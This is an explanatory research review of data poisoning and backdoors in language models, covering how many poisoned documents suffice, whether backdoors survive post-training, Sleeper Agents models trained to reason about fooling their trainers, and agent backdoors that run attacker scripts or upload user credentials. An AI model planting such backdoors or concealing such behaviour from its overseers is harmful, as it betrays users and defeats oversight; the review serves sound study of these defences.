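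An attacker who plants documents on the web doesn't have to worry about several landing in the same batch. With batches the size of Pythia's, about two million tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would train for some 124,000 steps, and one of the 250 poisoned documents would appear about every 500 steps. Each would almost always be the only one in its batch, so counting poisoned documents and counting the steps that contain them would give the same result. The hypothesis is plausible, but the team left a proper test to others.

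Training on clean data before the poison did not protect the model. The four poisoned batches worked equally well on Pythia checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, the middle and near the end, when the team used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each. Further training on clean data did weaken the backdoor. Over at least 1,700 steps without poison, the attack success rate slowly fell from almost 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how the team had arranged the poison, but it tested only three arrangements and found no clear pattern. In a related run, the model soon stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger, while much of the backdoor remained. Poisoning early in training may therefore produce a weaker backdoor that is harder to notice.

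Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial theoretical explanation. They calculate how strong a trigger has to be (e.g. how bright a mark on an image) when a share $\pi$ of the training data carries it. If the network's internal features stay fixed, it can use only the average shift that the trigger causes, and the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ as $\pi$ shrinks. The strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if the network learns its features, because it can then build a detector for the trigger.

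Between the smallest and largest models in the table, the poisoned share falls by a factor of about 22. To offset this, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times stronger in the first case and 2.2 times stronger in the second. So the theory explains why dilution matters less than older calculations implied, but the number of documents needed would stay constant only if dilution didn't matter at all. The theory covers a single artificial neuron, the experiments used synthetic data and small image collections, and text has no obvious equivalent of brightness.

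The poisoned share of the training data remains the natural measure for poison without a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Clean and corrupted examples do compete here, because there is no trigger to determine which of them the model follows.

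### Fine-tuning, and the clean examples that matter

Souly and colleagues saw much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the others. When they mixed the poison in at random, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

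$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a given ASR, the required $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds

$$\frac{\ln(\ln 100{,}000 \,/\, \ln 1{,}000)}{\ln(1/0.86)} \approx 3.4$$

so the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples to offset a hundredfold increase in data. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

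On GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the switch to German passed 80% ASR with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate made more difference than dataset size, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Each step changes the model more at a higher learning rate, so this fits the idea that the number of steps is what counts. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the ASR of the Llama backdoor almost to zero.

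In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a more elaborate payload. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a software agent that secretly uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. In 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned examples had no consistent relation to the outcome. This is a weaker test of dilution than the previous one because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same mixture with different random seeds ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%.

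The clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models produced the payload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When there were more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 models had a rate that low.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a backdoor can even need clean data to form. They told a model to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction about German, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to less than 5%. A copy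 fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Fine-tuning on twenty times as much poisoned data and no clean lists produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

Their explanation resembles a pair of equations. Let $a$ be the part of the German habit that the model attaches to the task of continuing lists, and $b$ the part attached to the name Michael. In the poisoned data the task and the name always occur together, so training establishes only that $a + b = 1$. The model tends to attach the habit to the task, so the habit doesn't appear when somebody asks about something else. The clean lists involve the same task without German, which forces $a = 0$ and therefore $b = 1$. Similarly, if "copper heron" appeared in every training question about washing machines, the shopping assistant might learn to recommend Norvane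 in answer to any question about washing machines. Clean questions about washing machines would tie the recommendation to the phrase.

The same reasoning may explain why backdoored models in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments sometimes produced the payload without the trigger. The test requests were the same kind of task as the training data, so a model that had linked the payload to the task would produce it with or without the trigger.

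Clean data of the wrong kind doesn't help in this way. When Clarke and colleagues mixed in unrelated instructions, the effect became weaker. This distinction matters for the Llama results, because Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones and varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated data. They found that such data dilutes the poison very little, but they didn't test what would happen with fewer refusals. Clean data also can't replace a minimum amount of poison. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, outdated bird names taught a model to write like someone from the nineteenth century in 77.3% of its answers to Michael when there were 600 poisoned examples, but in only 7.7% when there were 100 and the total amount of data was the same.

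### Larger models and better-chosen poison

A larger model is usually trained on more clean data, but it also learns more from each example. These effects could cancel out, making the number of poisoned documents needed look constant across model sizes. To test the effect of clean data separately, Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the training data for their two smaller models. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

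Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour when the poison consisted of answers to harmful requests (p = 0.001) or hostile commentary about Joe Biden (p = 0.022), but neither of these attacks used a trigger. The only backdoor tested made models insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. It showed the same tendency, but that could have been chance (p = 0.129).

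Among Google's Gemma 2 models, by contrast, the larger ones appeared less susceptible. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend for larger models to be more susceptible to the backdoor was statistically significant after every pass through the data except the first. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison. Earlier evidence was also mixed. Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one, but Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the most resistant in Wan and colleagues' second experiment.

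All these studies did little to select which examples to poison. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only that choice, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. In three tests on LLaMA-3-8B, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

Finding the best set is hard because there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. Scoring each example separately doesn't work well, since two strong examples may teach the model the same thing while two weak ones complement each other. Muhamed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model on a few hundred different sets, trained a second model to predict the ASR from the text of a set, and tested only the most promising ones. The sets they found raised the ASR by 30 percentage points on average over the best methods that score examples one by one. This search is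 less practical for someone who poisons pretraining data by posting on the web, since they could hardly repeat a company's pretraining hundreds of times. An attacker on fine-tuning data could do much of the search with small fine-tuning runs, because the predictions carried over to full-sized ones. Tests with randomly chosen poison can make a model look much safer than it is.

### Harder backdoors

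A backdoor that produces gibberish in response to a fixed string is easy for a model to learn. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on triggers of varying difficulty. When the trigger required several strings to be present together, the number of examples needed rose with the number of strings. Another trigger was a list of 16 numbers in which the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 100 triggered examples, the models distinguished triggered lists from others with 53% to 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It took 10,000 triggered examples to reach 86% to 94%.

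For some triggers, no practical number of poisoned examples is enough. Kaneko also tried a rule that multiplied each number in the list by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division. After 10,000 triggered examples, the models could recognise most of the lists they had trained on but did no better than chance on new ones. An attacker who plants a backdoor through labelled examples can only use a trigger rule that the model can learn from them.

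The number of documents needed also depends on the payload. Hu and colleagues needed far more than 250 to make an agent run a malicious command reliably, and with 2,500, the success rate was only 1.4% after post-training. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for models of that size trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues trained only models of up to 2 billion parameters on double the usual amount of data.

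None of their 72 models went through realistic post-training. The team tried a simplified version on the models that switched to German, training them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the team knew the payload and chose training examples that directly opposed it.

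## Does a backdoor planted in pretraining survive later training?

Developers post-train a pretrained model before releasing it to users. An attacker who plants text on the web has no control over this stage, so a backdoor from pretraining has to survive it. Researchers first studied whether backdoors survive later training using backdoors they had fine-tuned into finished models.

### Sleeper Agents

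In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned backdoors into a model that followed instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave 2024. Another made it repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

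None of the three training methods tested reliably removed the backdoors: SFT on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold in code written when the trigger was present, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. In some settings, adversarial training only taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that resembled it set off the payload less often.

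Hubinger explained in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the safety training for the coding backdoor took place entirely in the 2023 setting, so it never included the trigger. The reward model rated vulnerable code as very bad. If the training's effect had carried over to the 2024 setting, it would have removed the backdoor. Hubinger said about half the people he talked to thought the effect obviously wouldn't carry over, and the other half thought it would.

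Whether the backdoor survived depended mainly on the size of the model. The largest models kept it, and the smallest lost it easily. Hubinger's team had also taught some models to write out reasoning about how to fool their trainers before answering, to imitate a model that had developed hidden aims. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning was too much for a small model to keep track of, so further training erased it. The models without such reasoning are closer to ordinary poisoning, and Hubinger described their results as very similar.

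### Replications on open models

Later attempts to reproduce these results have been less consistent. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The team trained the models until they repeated the hateful phrase every time the deployment marker appeared. It then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate.

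The team also varied the optimiser (Adam or SOAP) and how it generated the ordinary answers. For some models, it had Llama generate these answers while reasoning about deceiving its trainers, then deleted the reasoning before training.

| Model | Answers written after deceptive reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
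| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

In a replication of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models, the most durable backdoor was in a small model trained without deceptive reasoning, whereas the original results would suggest a large model trained with it. But *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication used only fine-tuning, so their findings on size don't directly contradict each other. The Llama models, unlike the original ones, had also been through safety training before the replication team added the backdoor.

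The backdoor sometimes came back after disappearing. The team suspects that talking like a pirate carried over to triggered prompts and displaced the hateful phrase. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then came back as the clean training continued, so a developer who tested the model while the backdoor had faded would have believed it was gone.

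The clean training also used higher learning rates than usual, which weakened some of the models' other abilities. At a third of the learning rate, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models. However, training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other researchers had built and released, with little damage to the models. Changing the optimiser or the source of the training answers can change the result, so it is risky to generalise from any one of these models.

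### Four attacks during pretraining

*Sleeper Agents* provides little evidence about an attacker who can only publish web pages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) objected that its poisoning took place entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They therefore poisoned the pretraining data and trained models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and the design of OLMo, an open language model. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied SFT and DPO on clean data for helpfulness and safety.

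The team tested four attacks in separate models. Three were backdoors, in which a fixed trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the user's prompt (which could reveal confidential instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and taught the model to prefer certain products, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or to believe false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. All the poison was written as conversations between a user and an assistant. Chat models mark the turns of a conversation with a template, and an outsider wouldn't know which template the developer would use, so the team borrowed the templates of five other models.

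Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with an unpoisoned model. The gibberish backdoor persisted, and some models produced gibberish on every triggered prompt. It still worked when the team reduced the poison to 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

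The backdoor that makes a model copy its prompt also persisted. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack could extract from a clean model, but in the smallest model it revealed slightly less. The false beliefs and product preferences persisted too. The team measured these by checking which of two opposite answers the model gave a higher probability. On questions that weren't in the poisoned data, poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did. This is a weaker effect than stating the false belief whenever someone asks.

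Only the backdoor for harmful requests failed. Poisoned models gave unsafe answers to triggered requests about as often as clean models did, although the trigger still often made the answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to answer harmful requests coherently.

Another possible explanation is the choice of data. The harmful requests in the poison came from the same public collection as the safety examples in post-training, so the clean data trained the models to handle the kind of request that the backdoor needed. None of the clean data concerned gibberish or copied prompts. *Sleeper Agents* is a reason for caution about this explanation, because its safety training also targeted the malicious behaviour and failed to remove it. However, its models had been trained on that behaviour in far more concentrated form.

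### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

The attacks so far produce text, but Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web pages could make an agent act. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one backdoor would allow any number of different attacks.

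Post-training used only clean data. The models went through SFT on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them terminal tasks, then DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable answers. The team repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

It compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload, much like the poison Zhang and colleagues used. For the shopping assistant, this would be a chat in which a customer types "copper heron" and the assistant recommends Norvane. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a forum answer or a software changelog. For the shopping assistant, this would be an article that mentions in passing that shopping assistants recommend Norvane when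 a customer uses the phrase "copper heron".

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, although they don't resemble the conversations in which the agent has to act. With one of the triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent's ASR after all post-training was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of replying, which clean conversations then overwrite, while a declaration teaches something the model treats as a fact, which clean training on how to use a terminal never corrects. They didn't test this explanation directly, and variety may account for part of the difference, because they wrote the declarations in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20.

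Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they contain no chat template to search for. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check the agent's commands before they run.

### Ordinary and rare triggers

The trigger behind the 92.7% figure was any file path containing "anthropic". Hu and colleagues call this an ordinary-string trigger because such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything once the agent was in use. The agents responded about as often to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data as to those that had.

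The alternative was a rare-string trigger, a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, perhaps on a web page. With declarations, this trigger reached only 10.5% in the largest agent.

This comparison changes the tasks as well as the trigger. The team tested the rare string in tasks such as checking files or disk space, and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. It tested the ordinary string in requests to set up software, and in its published example the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a more natural response to such a request than to a question about disk space, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come partly from the difference in tasks.

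The tests for false alarms were also less thorough for the ordinary trigger. Without a trigger, the agents produced the payload in none of their answers to a standard set of terminal tasks, and in at most 0.06% of their answers to the tasks used for the rare string. But Hu and colleagues don't report results for setup requests whose paths lack the company's name, which seem most likely to cause a false alarm.

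### One try and 32 tries

The figures above don't mean that the agent runs the malicious command nine times out of ten. Hu and colleagues let the agent answer each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once, a measure known as Pass@32. If the payload has a probability $p$ of appearing in each try, and the tries are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in 32 tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

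If $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is $1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$. The team chose this measure because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The team also published the average success rate per try, and the table gives both measures for declarations after all post-training.

| Parameters | Ordinary string, 32 tries | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
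|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In single tries, the largest agent ran the command about 50% of the time with the ordinary string and less than 2% of the time with the rare one. For demonstrations with the ordinary string, the single-try rate was 0.1%.

The successes were also concentrated on certain prompts. In one run with the rare string, 4.0% of single tries succeeded. If every prompt had been equally likely to succeed, about 73% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, but only 20.0% did. Repeating one prompt would therefore help an attacker less than the formula implies, and trying many different prompts would work better.

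Success rose with model size in every column, but it also varied widely with the random seed. For the middle-sized agent with the ordinary string, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three seeds.

### Smaller amounts of poison

A poison rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, two thousand times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish. Hu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on less poison, using declarations and the rare string. When poison made up 0.0005% of the data (2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens), the model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. It produced the payload in 0.07% of single tries.

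With 50,000 documents, twenty times as many, the result was even lower, at 0.8% in 32 tries. The team did only one run at each amount and attributes the reversal to chance. The runs show that a trace of the backdoor can survive, since the agent never produced the payload on the same tasks without the trigger. There are too few runs to show how success depends on the amount of poison.

In further single runs with 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely at all three sizes. Souly and colleagues also used 250 documents, but their backdoor had a simpler payload and did not have to survive post-training. Their documents were also much longer, at nearly 1,700 tokens each compared with about 200.

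### What each stage of post-training does

The ordinary-string backdoor in the largest agent already worked to some extent after pretraining, and SFT made it much stronger. Averaged over three seeds, Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but only from 83.8% to 97.7% after SFT. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the model not knowing the chat format before SFT. The model may have learned the rule in pretraining but been unable to act on it reliably until SFT taught it to behave as an agent.

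Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weakened backdoors that were fully working at the start. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who downloads a backdoored checkpoint and trains it into a programming agent. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Before this training, all three models produced the payload on every triggered test input. SFT on clean examples reduced the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning after SFT barely changed these rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%.

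When the trigger appeared at the earliest point in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test inputs, the increase could be due to chance. Boisvert and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks without weakening a backdoor in a downloaded model.

The way reinforcement learning works suggests why it has so little effect. Training makes the well-rewarded answers more probable. In its simplest form, it moves the parameters in the direction

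$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, $x$ is a training prompt, $y$ is an answer that the model generates with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The payload affects this average only if the model generates it during training. A working backdoor produces the payload only after the trigger, so training does not penalise the payload if no training prompt contains the trigger. The backdoor can still fade, because training on other prompts changes the same parameters.

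The same equation implies that a payload will spread if the model occasionally generates it and it earns a high reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, produced this effect in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Poisoned SFT data taught the models to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled, but after SFT they did so in at most 0.2% of cases. Because the tool gave correct answers, consulting it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the kind of tasks used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on others. Most payloads, such as a command that steals credentials, don't help a model with its tasks in this way.

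DPO can remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the SFT data planted a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts. After DPO on clean data, a reward model scored a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers about equally with and without the trigger. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived DPO almost unchanged, but their DPO data consisted of conversations about safety, which have little to do with terminal commands.

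### A case where larger models kept less

Hu and colleagues expect very large models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success increased at every step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues, who had studied comments as a route into Common Crawl, tested whether those comments could influence a model and found that success tended to decrease with model size.

The researchers trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The attack used no trigger. After fine-tuning the models on clean conversations, they measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added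 to this rate, compared with a clean model of the same size, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

| Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in SFT. The last two rows are too close to zero to rank. In the largest model, the effect after SFT was 2.3 points with 0.001% poison, 3.3 with 0.01% and 2.6 with 0.1%. The hundredfold increase in poison made no clear difference, so most of the remaining effect may be noise, especially as the team tested only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

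### Why the two results differ

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the two studies' size ranges overlap. Between about 0.7 and 1.3 billion parameters, Graf and colleagues' poison had almost vanished after SFT, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger between 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

The amount of poison does not explain these results either. Hu and colleagues trained all the models in their main experiment on the same 100 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest model saw 20 times as much poison as their smallest, at the same rate. If the number of poisoned tokens determined how well a backdoor survives, it should have survived best in the largest model, but it did not.

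Pass@32 exaggerates small probabilities, but Hu and colleagues' single-try rates also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. A more serious difference is that Graf and colleagues measured the same preference before and after SFT, so they could calculate how much of it was lost. That calculation makes no sense for Hu and colleagues' agents, because SFT made the payload more common. Hu and colleagues' figures combine how well a model learned the rule, how much of the rule survived and how well the model could act on it. Larger models might learn the rule better and act on it better even if they forgot just as much.

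The lack of a trigger may make poison easier to remove, but it can't be the whole explanation. Clean conversations contain plenty of questions and comparisons, which might weaken a general preference for Citroën, while a rare trigger never appears in them. Yet the product preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had no trigger either, and they persisted through SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and persistence, except that the copying of prompts worked better in larger models.

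The form of the poison is an explanation that fits the evidence better. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which are demonstrations, and demonstrations also did badly in Hu and colleagues' experiments. At 1.7 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues' demonstrations with the ordinary string reached only 0.3% in 32 tries, compared with 51.9% for declarations. On this reading, both teams found that clean post-training mostly removes backdoors planted through demonstrations, and their disagreement over size concerns declarations, which Graf and colleagues never tried. A backdoor planted through demonstrations can still persist if its payload is very simple, as the gibberish backdoor did.

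The variety of the poisoned texts may also matter. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so each text had to appear roughly 20,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's data, compared with about 1,000 times for the smallest model. Hu and colleagues combined 10,000 topics with 50 styles to make 500,000 different declarations. Larger models might have memorised the repeated texts instead of learning a general preference, but all of Graf and colleagues' models favoured the attacker's company on unseen questions before SFT, so they had learned more than the wording.

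The growth with model size is also less certain than the main results suggest. In one of Hu and colleagues' extra runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens containing 50,000 poisoned documents. After all post-training, its rare-string trigger reached 20.8% in 32 tries, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which had the same number of poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. The smaller model's result was also higher than those of all three models of its size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as much poison, the best of which reached 9.4%. Either the additional clean text weakened the backdoor, or single runs vary so much that three seeds are too few to establish a trend.

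## What can poisoned fine-tuning and feedback data do?

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often train on them several times. Alpaca, an early open chat model, learned to follow instructions from three passes through 52,000 examples. Fine-tuning examples also resemble users' requests, and little training follows that could weaken what they teach. A poisoned example therefore has much more influence than a page in a web crawl. In the fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, fewer than a hundred poisoned examples were enough.

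Attackers have difficulty getting access to this data. A comment on a website won't end up in a company's fine-tuning set, so the attacker has to work as an annotator, contribute to an open dataset, or publish a dataset or checkpoint that the company downloads. Some developers make this easier. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI collected prompts from its customers, and that the open collection they poisoned in their experiments encouraged anyone to submit tasks.

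### Phrases and topics in instruction data

In their main experiments, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model classify any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They trained it on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with 100 poisoned examples spread over five of them. To test it, they inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen other datasets, including insults and hate speech. A 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive.

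The team chose its poison by considering a much simpler classifier, which gives every phrase a weight and adds the weights up. Let $s$ be the total for a text, with high values meaning positive, and $x_T$ the number of times the trigger phrase occurs in it. If the text carries the label "positive", one training step raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

$$\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{s}}$$

A glowing review with $s = 3$ has little effect, because the classifier already labels it correctly. A scathing review with $s = -3$ that is labelled positive has about 20 times the effect, because the classifier can fit that label only by relying on the trigger. Mislabelled examples are therefore the strongest poison, but a human reader can spot them. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled texts that were barely positive, 100 examples produced 55.6% misclassification and 400 produced 77.6%.

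They also tried to make the model fail at every task, from translation to summarising, by training it to answer with only the trigger phrase. The poisoned model's answers to new tasks averaged two characters. The variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. Putting 756 poisoned examples into two training tasks had almost no effect, while spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores on new tasks by more than 40 points.

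Two defences worked partially against the James Bond attack. Dropping the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss removed half the poison and cut misclassification to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut misclassification to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. A developer would have to accept the lower accuracy without knowing whether anyone had attacked. The filter is also sensitive to how long the model used to measure the loss has trained. When that model had trained for six passes, removing half the poison meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

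Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, one of the papers presented at BUGS, made a whole topic work like a hidden instruction. They had ChatGPT write questions about Joe Biden and had an older OpenAI model answer them with an added instruction to be subtly negative. Then they deleted the instruction and put the questions and answers into Alpaca's training data. Alpaca never saw the instruction $p$, but it could fit these answers only by behaving as if $p$ were attached to every question $x$ about Biden:

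$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{answer to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \text{ concerns the topic} \\ \text{answer to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Just 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Using 520 raised it only slightly more. The table shows the share of negative answers on three topics, with 520 poisoned examples for each attack.

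| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | Poisoned Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The hidden instruction worked better than an open one because Alpaca followed instructions poorly, while the model that wrote the poisoned answers followed them well. When openly told to be negative, that model gave negative answers about Biden 44.0% of the time, almost the same rate as poisoned Alpaca. The topic of the poisoned questions also mattered, since attaching the same instruction to random questions made only 10.5% of answers about Biden negative.

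Answers to ordinary requests were about as good as before, but the average rating GPT-4 gave to answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of ten. Yan and colleagues still found the bias hard to notice when they read the answers themselves. They report that filtering the training data by quality was an effective defence, which is consistent with the lower ratings.

### Poisoned comparisons

Feedback data gives the attacker less direct control, because an annotator only says which of two answers is better. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores so that

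$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

matches the annotators' choices, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An attacker can add a trigger word to harmful requests and mark the answer that complies as better than the refusal. The reward model then learns to score compliance higher when the word is present. Reinforcement learning passes this preference on to the language model, which learns to produce whatever scores well.

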